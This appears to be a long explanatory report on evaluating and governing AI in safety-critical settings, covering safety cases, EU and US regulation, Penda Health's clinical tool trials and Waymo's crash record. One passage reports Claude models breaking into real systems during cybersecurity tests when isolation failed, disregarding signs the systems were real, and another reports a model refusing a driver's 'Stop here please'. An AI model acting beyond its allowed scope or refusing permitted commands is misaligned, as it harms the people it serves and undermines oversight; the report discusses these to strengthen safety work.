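*End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) compared seven versions of a clinical agent in controlled experiments, which were used to decide which changes went live. The median score rose from 84% to 95%, but the median can rise even when an update introduces a rare new failure. Some of the researchers work for the company that makes the agent.

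The team can agree a change plan before release, subject to the regulator's own rules on changes:

| Change to the invented robot | Work before it takes effect | Who approves |
|---|---|---|
| A patient moves to another bed | A program checks that the bed exists and is free | Ward staff |
| An edited instruction or new document | Regression tests on 3,000 requests, then new cases | The robot team and a senior nurse |
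| A new model version | All tests, silent running, then one ward | The hospital's safety officer |
| A new action, such as opening doors | A new hazard analysis, then all of the above | Outside the plan, so a new approval |

### A system that adapts

The third RobustifAI axis, adaptivity, goes further by making change part of the design. A fixed system can become less suitable as its surroundings change. *High Time for Pathology AI* cites a finding by Vela and colleagues that performance declined over time in 91% of 128 combinations of model and dataset. That figure covers several fields and is not an estimate of how many medical products will decline. On the hypothetical ward, a robot that learned the nurses' short forms, such as "Lind, lunch", would serve them better than one that kept asking.

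Some researchers therefore consider a single frozen evaluation unrealistic. They propose letting models change under the rules of a continuing trial, with constant monitoring (cited in *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software*, 2026).

An adapted system is no longer the system that the team tested. A robot that changed itself every night would handle only 1,000 requests between changes. By the rule of three, even a day without failures would show only that the failure rate of that day's version is below about 1 in 330.

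A model that is updated after release can also learn from data that its own predictions have influenced. Noori and colleagues studied BEACON, a model that predicts organ failure in an intensive care unit in Bern. Clinicians ordered a blood lactate test within four hours in 74% of cases after an alarm, compared with 60% at other times. The patients' decline may have caused both the alarms and the tests. But if the alarms prompted some of the tests, a model retrained on those records would learn partly from the effects of its own alarms.

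Bounded adaptation means setting limits, before the system goes into use, on what may change and by how much. The invented robot could add short forms to a list after a nurse approves each one. It could lengthen its wait for an answer from 20 seconds to at most 60, but never shorten it, and it could lower its speed but never exceed the tested maximum. The tray lock, the checker's rules and the ranking of nurses, patients and visitors would stay fixed. The team can then test both ends of each range in combination. The tests have to look for problems at low speeds too, because a slower robot spends longer in a doorway and is not always safer. Every change also needs a log entry and a way to undo it.

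Duke's rules for prompts that users save and reuse resemble this arrangement. A clinician may use a personal prompt without extra evidence but must check every output. Before it is shared with up to about five people, it must succeed on accuracy, completeness and relevance in more than 85% of cases, across at least five patients. Sharing it with up to about 20 people requires at least 30 evaluated runs and a central review. Use across the health system requires formal approval and continuing checks. By August 2026, users had saved 752 prompts, and two had reached the last level.

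These thresholds are low. With five patients, a score above 85% requires success on all five, which a prompt that fails 45% of the time would achieve in about one attempt in 20. Thirty runs without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate of about 10%. Yeh and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has independently validated the thresholds. The thresholds may suit a tool whose answers a clinician reads beside the cited sources, but not a robot that hands over medicine.

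*Responsible LLM Deployment for High-Stake Decisions by Decentralized Technologies and Human-AI Interactions* (2025) describes a system in which the model passes uncertain cases to experts, whose decisions are later used for fine-tuning. This data contains no cases in which the model was confidently wrong, so the robot's team should also have experts review a random sample of confident plans and add the results. The team should treat each fine-tuned model as a new version under the change plan.

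### When the parts around the model fail

An unchanged model can become unreliable when its surroundings change. BEACON's risk scores fell as its laboratory data aged, even among patients whose circulation failed within the next eight hours. Those patients' average score dropped from 0.18 when the last test was less than two hours old to 0.01 when it was more than 22 hours old. A clinician could mistake the low score for a sign that the patient was at low risk. The developers' earlier tests had shown only a minor effect because they left out moments with missing measurements.

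Missing answers need their own limit. *Evolution of an Artificial Intelligence-Powered Application for Mammography* describes monthly counts of absent and incomplete results, with an investigation if either exceeds 10%. On the hypothetical wards, 10% would be 100 lost requests a day, so the hospital needs a much lower limit, especially for requests about medicine.

In fault injection, engineers cause such failures on purpose and check that the system responds safely. The robot's team could do this on an empty ward with dummy trays:

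| Injected fault | Safe response | Failure to look for |
|---|---|---|
| The network drops while the robot is in a corridor | The robot moves clear of doors, stops and alerts staff | It waits in a doorway for the model's answer |
| The ward list arrives 20 minutes late | The robot refuses to plan from the old list | It delivers to a bed that has changed patients |
| The scanner repeats its previous result | The lock rejects a result with an old time stamp | The last patient's match opens the next tray |
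| The "tray delivered" signal disappears | The robot checks the tray before doing anything else | It fetches a second dose |

The team should also combine faults, because a single network failure could delay the ward list and block the call to the nurse at the same time. The four faults in the table make six pairs.

A test environment can be less isolated than its users assume. In September 2026, Anthropic described four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity testing. According to their instructions, the models were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. The company found that the models had tended to disregard evidence that the systems were real, and it believed the incidents would not have happened if the isolation had worked as intended. Before injecting faults, the hospital's team should check that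 the test robot can't reach the live medicine store or send orders to the real wards.

### Incidents and retirement

If reporting is easy, staff reports reveal problems that no monitor is designed to detect. After the evidence-check defect, Duke replaced informal messages with a form inside Scout, because sorting problems from those messages had become too slow as use grew. On the invented robot, a "something went wrong" button could save the last few minutes of the log, so a nurse would need to add only a sentence.

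The reports should also include near misses. A locked tray delivered to the wrong bed harms nobody, but it shows that a hazardous plan got past the rule checker. After each incident, the team should search the log for other deliveries under the same conditions, identify the patients affected, and add the case to the regression tests. The team should investigate before any retraining, because a new model would not remove the hazard if the cause was a wrong ward list.

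Some systems should be retired. Bornoff and colleagues list lasting decline in performance, unacceptable risk, changed requirements and loss of legal compliance as triggers for retirement or a new validation. They also want the organisation to preserve records and plan the removal so that no component keeps running unnoticed. To retire the robot, the hospital would cancel its access to patient data and the medicine store, remove its buttons from the wards and return its deliveries to porters. It would keep the logs, because a patient may report harm months later.

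*Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of research on AI after release, found many calls for clear ownership and decommissioning plans, but little direct evidence of how organisations monitor, adapt and retire models in routine practice.

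## The safety case and approval by regulators

By the time the hypothetical delivery robot is ready for the wards, its team has a hazard list, thousands of test results, a proof about the tray lock, trials with nurses and a log of every change. Someone outside the team, such as the hospital's board or a regulator, then has to decide whether the robot is safe enough. The team connects these pieces in a safety case, which *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu et al., 2026) defines as a documented, structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated context.

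A safety case starts with a claim, a statement about the system that is either true or false. Engineers break it into smaller claims until evidence can settle each one. Evidence is a record that a reviewer can check, such as a test log or a proof, and the argument is the reasoning that links the evidence to the claim. Every argument also depends on assumptions, which are conditions the team relies on without demonstrating them. A defeater is a reason the argument might fail, such as tests that left out visiting hours.

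This format suits railways and aircraft better than generative models, which have no full specification and can change whenever a supplier updates them. Lee and colleagues add that developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training it, and that there is often no agreed right answer to test against. In that case, the team can claim only that the system is no worse than whatever it replaces. The team therefore has to keep revising the case for as long as the system runs.

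### A short case for the robot

The top claim in a safety case needs to specify a place, a software version and a maximum rate of hazardous actions: "On wards 3 to 6, between 6 a.m. and 10 p.m., release 14 of the robot acts hazardously at most once in 3.65 million instructions." This rate is the hospital's safety target. The supporting argument is that the robot can hurt somebody only in the three ways on the hazard list, that each is rare enough, and that the evidence still applies to the robot on the ward.

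| Smaller claim | Evidence | Assumption | Defeater |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot releases a tray only to the patient on its label | Proof that the lock stays shut without a match; scanner trials with mismatched wristbands | Every patient wears the right wristband | Nurses bypass the scanner when wristbands are wet |
| It never moves near people faster than it can stop | Braking tests; trials in which the motion layer had to stop hazardous plans | The floor gives full grip | A freshly mopped corridor halves the braking power |
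| It keeps exits and the paths of beds clear | Fault injection, such as a network failure near a doorway | The map shows every exit | Building work opens a temporary exit |
| The test results still apply | One release number for model, instructions, documents and rules; regression tests | The supplier leaves the pinned version alone | The supplier changes it without notice |

The rates behind the first three claims must add up to no more than the target. The case also assumes that the hazard list is complete, which no test can establish.

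Suppose a reviewer adds a defeater to the first claim: the pharmacy might put the wrong tablets in a correctly labelled tray. The scanner would still approve the handover. The team could remove the defeater by scanning each packet when staff load the tray. It could record the defeater as unresolved and let the board decide whether to accept the risk. Or it could point out that the claim covers only the label, and leave the contents to the pharmacy. That last answer is honest only if the pharmacy knows about the hazard and agrees to control it.

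### Why the layers can't simply be multiplied

The collision claim relies on two safety layers, the rule checker and the motion layer. The hospital's estimate of 1 hazardous action in 10 million instructions, or about 0.4 in ten years, multiplies the model's 1 in 1,000 by the layers' miss rates of 1 in 100 each, as if the layers failed independently. The correct formula is

P(hazardous action) = P(hazardous plan) × P(checker misses it) × P(motion layer misses it, given that the checker did)

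The last factor concerns only plans that the checker has already wrongly accepted, and those are probably the difficult ones. The table shows how much depends on this factor.

| Share of the checker's misses that the motion layer also misses | Hazardous actions | Expected in ten years | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (independent layers) | 1 in 10 million | 0.4 | 31% |
| 1 in 37 | 1 in 3.7 million | 1.0 | 63% |
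| 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million | 3.7 | 97% |
| All | 1 in 100,000 | 36.5 | Almost 100% |

At 1 in 10 the robot misses its target by a wide margin, although each layer, tested separately, still misses only 1 in 100.

Layers can fail together even if they share no parts. Suppose a tenth of the hazardous plans arise during visiting hours. The ward is crowded then, so the checker's record of who is where goes out of date, and visitors' legs block the motion layer's laser scanner. Each layer misses 1 in 10 hazardous plans during visiting hours and none at other times, so each misses 1 in 100 overall. But the motion layer misses 1 in 10 of the hazardous plans that get past the checker, because they all arise during visiting hours.

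Testing the motion layer on plans that the checker missed takes less work if the team only needs to show a failure rate of at most 1 in 37. By the rule of three, that requires about 111 missed plans with no failures, or about 11,000 hazardous plans in total, which is feasible in a simulator that reproduces the crowd. In this example, the team could also park the robot during visiting hours, which is an easy remedy. Otherwise, the team should state independence as an assumption in the safety case, with the crowded ward as its defeater.

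### Two appraisals of driving systems

In *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*, Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026) applied the format to cars that take spoken or written instructions. They built a safety case for SimLingo, a vision-language-action model that drives a simulated car using only a camera. They began with the car industry's standard hazard analysis and listed nine situations, including intersections, lane changes, overtaking and reversing. For each, they worked out what would happen if the car obeyed a dangerous instruction. They also added the expected result of obeying a safe one, which the standard analysis leaves out.

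The result is two reusable argument patterns, one for arguing that the car rejects dangerous instructions and one for arguing that it accepts safe ones. The second is needed because a car that rejected every instruction would never reach its destination. An engineer with a different instruction-following car could fill in the same patterns and would at least know which situations need evidence.

The SimLingo safety case can't support a claim about real roads because its top claim, that SimLingo is sufficiently safe to use, applies only inside a driving simulator called CARLA. Yu and colleagues leave ambiguous and adversarial instructions to future work, but a real passenger may give an ambiguous instruction such as "go round him". Their method also needs somebody to label each instruction as safe or dangerous in its context. On the road, the car would have to make that judgement itself, and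 whether it can is in doubt.

Feakins, Habli and colleagues (2026), in *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, used a similar method and reached a more negative result. They examined Talk2Drive, open-source software that transcribes a driver's speech and uses a language model to pick a command that moves the car. Their argument concerned one hazard, delayed steering, which could result from the model responding too slowly or failing to do what the driver reasonably wants. The car industry's AI safety document, ISO/PAS 8800, treats the second cause as a question of value alignment. The researchers tested each of four models with 30 spoken commands.

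| Model | Average time from speech to command | Longest time | Commands matching a keyword rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.8 s | 4.6 s | 17 of 30 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.1 s | 4.5 s | 21 of 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.7 s | 5.2 s | 18 of 30 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 17.5 s for the model alone | 105 s | 19 of 30 |

A car at 100 km/h covers about 50 metres in 1.8 seconds. The last column measures agreement with a simple rule, not correctness, and the rule's output for "Please speed up" was a change to the left lane. Individual errors are more informative. GPT-3.5 Turbo refused the command "Stop here please". In the Claude run, speech recognition returned an empty transcript for "Slow down and move to the right lane", and the system still chose a change to the left lane.

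Feakins and colleagues showed the gaps in their safety argument. They could not complete the branch on alignment because nobody has specified how a safety monitor for it would work, and the delays they measured undermined the branch on speed. Their 30 commands are enough to prove that these failures happen, but not to estimate how often. All four models are now out of date, and a faster one might repair the branch on speed. The result also may not apply to designs that put a conventional planner and a collision check between the language model and the vehicle's controls.

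### Language models as critics

Finding defeaters is slow, and engineers dislike attacking their own arguments, so researchers have used language models to do it. Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026), in *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, analysed 172 defeaters that GPT-4 had written in an earlier experiment. Seventy-five concerned a car's adaptive cruise control, and 97 concerned the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN, from its own beam.

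The better objections were specific. One was that the safety argument for the collider relied entirely on a single monitoring system to detect beam loss, and it included the claim affected. A weaker one was that the effectiveness of the car's radar was uncertain, with no link to any claim.

Two reviewers scored each defeater on what flaw it identified, where the flaw lay and why it mattered. They often disagreed, and Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, never rose above 0.442. On why the cruise control defeaters mattered, they agreed in 42 of 75 cases, about as often as chance would predict.

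Rohlinger and colleagues trained a classifier to replace this scoring, and report that its scores match each reviewer's more closely than the reviewers' scores match each other. Their data also show that it is lenient. Of the 92 defeaters in the disputed set for the "why" question, each reviewer gave the top mark to 56, and the classifier gave it to 86. A filter that passes nearly everything saves little work, but leniency is the better error in a safety case, because a weak defeater takes up an hour of an engineer's time, while a wrongly discarded one may do much more harm.

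None of these scores measures how many serious defeaters GPT-4 missed. Rohlinger and colleagues also cite Graydon's warning that such searches tend to produce hazards and failure conditions instead of flaws in the logic, and so may not replace a safety analysis. Once the hospital has finished its own list of defeaters, it could reasonably ask a language model other than the robot's planner for more, and have a named person answer each one in writing.

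### The danger of confirmation

Leveson, whose accident model underlies the robot's hazard analysis, has long objected that safety cases invite confirmation bias, because people who have to show that a system is safe look for evidence that it is. The standard example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that had a safety case but caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that a widespread assumption that the aircraft was "safe anyway" had undermined work on the safety case.

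The SimLingo method is open to this objection. Its published algorithm searches the system's documents for evidence to support each of the lowest-level claims, but has no step that searches for evidence against them. Yu and colleagues invite analysts to repair weaknesses they find in the patterns, but analysts who aren't looking for weaknesses may find none. Feakins and colleagues quote a question from the standard for drawing such arguments, "What if I can't convince myself", and responded to it by publishing an incomplete safety case.

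Defeaters help only if the team can't choose the easy ones. The hospital could have people outside the project write them before testing starts, and could show the board every defeater that remains open. It should also decide in advance which open defeaters would stop the release. A team under pressure can still find arguments for getting around these safeguards. Leveson proposes spending the effort on hazard analysis instead, to find ways the system could fail. The two approaches are compatible, since a safety case depends on hazard analysis for much of its support.

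### Robustness audits

An audit brings in people who did not build the safety case. Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026) distinguish auditing from testing in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*. A test shows how a system behaved under certain conditions, while auditors judge whether the evidence is adequate for the claim and state the limits of that judgement. They need a precise claim to assess, such as the hospital's limit on wrong plans in noise of up to 70 decibels.

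The auditor's access matters as much. Some auditors can only send requests to the model and read its answers, others can inspect its parameters, and others also receive code, training data and internal test results. An auditor of the hypothetical robot could have full access to the rule checker and the lock, but may only be able to send requests to the language model if it runs on a supplier's servers.

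Owotogbe and colleagues reviewed 74 studies, derived 43 requirements for an audit framework and had 128 practitioners rate them. About 81% of the ratings expressed agreement. The practitioners' feedback also led to a 44th requirement, on components and suppliers outside the auditee's control. The literature had underrated this issue, which is the hospital's main weakness. The ratings show that practitioners find the requirements sensible, but nobody has yet tried them in a real audit to see whether they catch faults.

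### The EU AI Act

European law will require some of this evidence, but later than lawmakers first planned. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready in time.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation, which covers robots and other machines |
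| 2 December 2027 | The AI Act's high-risk duties for listed uses, such as critical infrastructure and biometrics |
| 2 August 2028 | The high-risk duties for AI in regulated products such as medical devices; by the same date, AI requirements for machinery |

These dates no longer depend on the standards. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advises companies not to count on a further extension.

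Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of robustness throughout their life and to be resilient to errors, faults and inconsistencies, which a maker may achieve through backups or fail-safe plans. If a system keeps learning after deployment, its maker must also limit feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. Article 14 requires makers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, override an output and stop the system. The Act sets no numerical threshold for either duty, so a maker could formally meet Article 14 by adding an approval button, even if tired nurses always press it. A provider that breaches its duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

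Harmonised standards should supply the missing detail. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes them as translating legal requirements into technical specifications. The only one so far is EN 18286, on quality management, which the Commission announced on 19 October 2026, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) explains that a provider who follows it is presumed to conform with Article 17. Article 17 concerns how a company organises its work, so the presumption doesn't extend to robustness or oversight. Portail Qualité, Luxembourg's quality portal, still lists the standards on risk management and human oversight as drafts. The European document on robustness that Tamponi and colleagues examined in 2025 gives only an overview of ways to assess neural networks.

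To save time, CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) allows the two standards bodies to skip the final vote on an AI standard after a positive consultation and leave the comments for the next version. A provider might therefore build to a standard with known faults that have been left for a later version. In the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published in late November, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho called on the Commission to make the development of AI standards more open.

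### Where the robot falls

The delivery robot is probably a machine in law. Since the 2026 amendment, most of the AI Act's high-risk duties no longer apply directly to machines. The Commission must write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from EUROGIP, a French body concerned with occupational risks, notes that a manufacturer should then need one conformity assessment instead of two, but that the effect depends on what the new requirements contain. The robot's makers are therefore designing it before those requirements have been published, although the general safety requirements for machines still apply.

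Makers also have to decide whether the language model counts as a safety component. The amended definition covers components meant to prevent or reduce risks and components whose failure endangers people. A maker could argue that the model only plans errands, which is a convenience. That argument fails if a bad plan can hurt somebody, but it is stronger if the lock, the scanner and the motion layer stop every bad plan. Good protection around a model might therefore move the model outside the strictest rules. The Commission's guidelines on classification were still a draft on 20 November 2026, when Legal 500 published its summary. Under the draft, having a person involved in the decision doesn't by itself take a system out of the high-risk class.

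Other parts of the law are hard to apply to generative models. For medical devices, the 2026 regulation gives the bodies that assess products one competence code for generative AI and another for emerging technologies such as AI agents. A clinical assistant that writes a plan and carries it out seems to belong under both. High-risk systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt from the Act's high-risk duties until their design changes significantly. A maker whose supplier replaces the language model every three months has to judge whether a new version counts as a significant design change. One amendment should help with suppliers. Legal 500 reports that providers of high-risk systems now need written agreements with the companies that supply their models, tools and components.

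### Medical devices in the United States

The FDA published its final guidance on clinical decision support software in January 2026. According to a law-firm article on Mondaq, the guidance reflects the distinction between software that supports health professionals and software that falls under medical device rules. US law exempts software from these rules only if it meets several conditions, including that it advises a professional, does not analyse medical images or signals, and lets the professional independently review the basis for its advice.

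The last condition is hard to apply to a language model. Its advice comes from a computation that nobody can follow, and its explanation may not match that computation. Cited sources give a clinician something to check, but physicians in Chanda and colleagues' experiment abandoned correct answers more often when a source seemed to support wrong advice. A tool that advises patients directly can't use the exemption, however good its explanations are.

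In August 2026 the FDA opened a discussion on generative AI in medical devices, covering risk assessment, evaluation before sale and monitoring afterwards. The questions are still open. The most important one for a hospital buying such a device is how much evidence is enough when nobody can list all its possible outputs.

### Aviation

Aviation has its own approval system, and the AI Act applies to it only indirectly. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* adds the same paragraph to seven articles of the civil aviation law, requiring the Commission to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes rules on AI safety components. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* calls this a technical correction that leaves the existing aviation authorities in charge.

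The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued its first formal proposal on AI trustworthiness, Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, for comment in November 2025. It builds on earlier concept papers that divide AI into three levels: assistance to a person, teamwork with a person, and advanced automation. The agency's guidance so far concentrates on the first two. In it, EASA asks applicants to define the operating domain and show that the training data represent it.

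An aircraft maker can do this for a network it trained on photographs of runways, but not for a general-purpose language model that another company trained on web-scale text. Feakins and colleagues describe the same loss of control in the car industry, where makers used to follow a model from data collection to testing but now receive it finished. Until regulators accept other kinds of evidence, the practical course for an aircraft maker is to keep the language model out of functions that affect flight safety, or to put a conventional component it can certify between the model and the aircraft's controls.

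## Results from clinics, road vehicles and a nuclear plant

A safety case predicts how a system will behave, and records from daily use can show whether the prediction holds. Three deployments offer very different amounts of this evidence. In Kenya, a language model reviews clinicians' decisions during patient visits. In several US cities, Waymo's cars carry passengers without a driver. At the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, staff use a generative AI tool to search documents. The eight steps from requirements to safety argument give a common way to examine all three.

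### AI Consult in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi and receives more than 1,000 visits a day. Clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year of supervised practice, see most of the patients.

Penda's first decision aid, from 2019, used decision trees rather than AI. Built into the medical record software, they reminded clinicians of the guidelines for some common conditions. Together with other quality work, they raised adherence to guidelines from 40% to over 90% within a year. But the rules were too narrow for the variety of patients in primary care, so many errors remained. Nobody could list the remaining situations in advance, which is a good reason to try a language model.

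The first version of the new tool, AI Consult, gave feedback only when a clinician clicked a button. Penda's quality team checked 100 random cases and found no unsafe advice in the 99 it could assess. By the rule of three, this is consistent with an unsafe rate of up to 3%. Clinicians used the tool in only about 60% of visits and often ignored correct advice.

The second version, from January 2025, runs in the background. Whenever a clinician finishes a part of the record, such as the diagnosis or the medicines, the software sends the notes to GPT-4o, which returns a green, yellow or red rating with a reason. Green needs no action, and the clinician can open or ignore a yellow alert. A red alert covers the screen until the clinician acknowledges it, but the clinician still makes the decision. Penda preferred GPT-4o to slower reasoning models because changing a plan is awkward once the clinician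 has explained it to the patient.

Testing before release revealed a loop in which acknowledging one red alert triggered a check of half-written notes, which produced another red alert. By watching clinicians at work, Penda found a problem that the testing had missed: many simultaneous requests were slowing the answers. Engineers had to rework the software to bring the average response time below three seconds.

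### What the 2025 study found

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* compared clinicians who saw the software's alerts with colleagues whose alerts it logged but did not show. Penda randomly assigned the clinicians within each of 15 clinics, 57 to work with the tool and 49 without it. The study reports 39,849 visits, but its two groups add up to 39,579. A panel of 108 physicians, who did not know about the tool, rated the notes from 5,666 of the visits.

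| Type of error | Reduction in the first month | Reduction in the main period | Visits per error avoided, main period |
|---|---|---|---|
| History taking | 16.7% | 31.8% | 11.3 |
| Choice of tests | 13.8% | 10.3% | 27.8 |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% | 16.0% | 18.1 |
| Treatment | 4.3% | 12.7% | 13.9 |

The last two columns together imply that treatment errors fell from about 57% of visits to about 49% with the tool, so the raters still found a treatment error in almost half of the visits where it was used.

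In the first month, clinicians had received training but little encouragement, and the reductions in diagnostic and treatment errors were small enough to be due to chance. Penda then appointed respected colleagues as coaches, told each clinician how they compared with their peers, and praised those who used the tool well. It tracked the share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert, which started at 35% to 40% in both groups. The share fell to 20% among clinicians who saw the alerts and stayed at about 40% among the others.

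Penda credits this active rollout for much of the effect, which is plausible but not proven. The team also made the software faster and adjusted its alerts during the first month, and no group received the improved software without the coaching. Ranking clinicians by unresolved alerts is also risky, since a clinician can improve their rank by following a wrong alert.

The reductions are based on physicians' reading of the notes, and the tool encourages fuller notes, so some of the improvement may be in the notes rather than the care. Pairs of raters agreed only moderately better than chance on whether a visit contained an error. OpenAI, which makes the model, funded the study and took part in the analysis. When Penda phoned patients eight days later, 3.8% of those in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. Chance could explain the difference,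 and only about 39% of patients answered.

### What the randomised trial found

A larger test of patient outcomes followed almost immediately. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), randomly assigned 103 of Penda's clinical officers to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care elsewhere or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis.

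Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients with the tool and 2.0% without it. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment reversed the direction of the estimate, and the trial did not show a benefit. The trial could have detected a halving of the failure rate, from 2% to 1%, but a tool with a smaller effect can still be useful.

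In 2,000 records, expert reviewers were more likely to rate the documented diagnosis and treatment plan as appropriate when the clinician had used the tool (odds ratios of 1.74 and 1.71). Better notes didn't lead to measurably better health within two weeks, partly because about 98% of patients avoided treatment failure without the tool, which left little room for improvement. Two weeks may also be too short to detect some benefits. Michigan Public (2026) describes an infant whose heart defect a Nairobi clinical officer believes she would have missed without the tool, and the harm from missing it might have appeared only months later.

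In the trial, experts reviewed 1,000 of the red alerts and rated 91.8% as safe and appropriate or mostly so, and 4.2% as at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%, and the experts considered the clinician's choice justified in only 28.4%. Since most of the advice was good, ignoring good alerts was probably a bigger problem than following bad ones. Unlike the 2025 study, the trial offered no incentives to use the tool. Nobody has yet tested whether the coaching that reduced errors on paper also improves patients' health.

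Reviewers found no link between the tool and any of the 33 serious adverse events, which included six deaths. Even if the tool caused no serious harm among the 4,693 patients in the AI group, that result would be consistent with a true rate of one serious harm in about 1,600 patients. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that detecting a modest difference in such rare events would take more than 100,000 patients.

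ChatGPT Health, which underrated the urgency of many emergencies in the test described earlier, advises the public directly. A patient who receives wrong reassurance at home may never reach anyone who could correct it, whereas Penda's patients are already with a clinician. The test used written cases, so its results aren't directly comparable with those from Penda's clinics.

### Which steps Penda took

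Penda was strongest on requirements, human use and release. It gave the model a narrow job, left every decision to clinicians, ran the tool silently for half of them and reviewed safety reports throughout. Its release controls still failed briefly during the trial, when a configuration error gave some clinicians in the control group access to the tool.

The weakest step was checking the model's output. The model chooses the colour of each alert by following instructions in its prompt, and neither study describes a separate program that checks the medical advice. For instance, Penda wanted missing vital signs to trigger a red alert and taught the model this rule with examples. A few lines of conventional code could detect a missing temperature every time.

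The safety argument also had no outside reviewer with authority over the product. Kenya's medical device regulator decided the tool was outside its scope, although ethics committees approved the research and an independent board monitored the trial.

### Waymo's record against human drivers

Waymo, owned by Alphabet, says that its driving software uses foundation models. Its published crash figures describe the whole system, so they can't show how much of the safety comes from the learned models and how much from the checks around them. Those checks include acceptance criteria for every new software version, a safety case, and remote workers who answer questions when a car meets an unusual situation.

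By the end of June 2026, the cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag opens in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

Comparing Waymo's cars fairly with human drivers requires several adjustments. Waymo must report even minor contacts to the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, while human drivers often don't report crashes. The company therefore counts only more serious outcomes and raises the human injury rate to allow for the roughly 32% of injury crashes that are not reported to the police. It also weights the human figures towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and includes crashes regardless of who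 caused them.

The result doesn't depend much on the correction for unreported crashes. Without it, the human injury rate would be about 2.6 per million miles and the reduction would be 74%. The figure for serious injuries is based on only about three Waymo crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. Even allowing for chance, the reduction would lie between about 85% and 99%.

An independent analysis by IIHS, a research institute funded by US insurers, found a similar result. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) examined crash reports from 2021 to 2024, excluding duplicates and events too minor for an ordinary driver to report to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer reportable crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes. The reduction in reportable crashes was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco,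 and in Austin the rate was 4% higher, though the sample was small. IIHS also criticised the federal data. Other companies don't publish their driverless mileage, so nobody can calculate their crash rates.

### What the crash comparison leaves open

The human benchmark includes old cars and drunk, tired and distracted drivers. It is the right comparison for judging whether replacing today's traffic with Waymo's cars would reduce injuries, but it doesn't show that the cars drive better than a sober, attentive person. Waymo partly addresses this limitation by citing an insurance study over 25 million miles, in which its cars had 90% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars from recent model years.

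Deaths are too rare to compare separately. If human drivers had one fatal crash per 100 million miles, to take a round number, a driverless service would have to drive 300 million miles without one to show with 95% confidence that its rate was lower. The comparison also leaves out freeways, where Waymo has driven few miles, and covers cities with little snow.

The total also covers many versions of the software. To show from road data alone that a new version causes serious injuries no more often than human drivers do, Waymo would need about 14 million miles without a serious-injury crash, by the rule of three. At an assumed 5 million miles a week, that would take almost three weeks, during which the public would already be exposed to the risk. The safety case therefore has to justify the release before road data can confirm it.

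Crash rates also miss dangerous behaviour that happens not to cause a crash.

### School buses

In the United States, drivers must generally stop for a school bus that is loading or unloading children with its red lights flashing. In autumn 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation after a media report that a Waymo car had failed to stop. The school district in Austin, Texas, reported 19 such cases in one school year. In one of them, the car drove past the bus just after a child had crossed in front of the car, while the child was still in the road.

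The cars had usually slowed or stopped, then driven on too soon. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* quotes the company's explanation that it had designed the software not to hold up priority vehicles, including school buses. If the software calculated that the waiting car might be blocking the bus, the car could drive on to clear the way. Two reasonable requirements, to stop for school buses and to avoid blocking them, conflicted, and no fixed rule put the children's safety first. The recall covered software versions from 20 August until the release of 5 November, which suggests that an update introduced the fault.

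Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles in December 2025, after it had already updated their software. Its safety chief told KSAT that the update had made the cars better than human drivers in this situation (*Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping*, 2025). The school district wanted more than a software update and asked Waymo to stop operating between 5:20 and 9:30 a.m. and between 3 and 7 p.m. This simple restriction of the operating domain would have worked regardless of how the software behaved.

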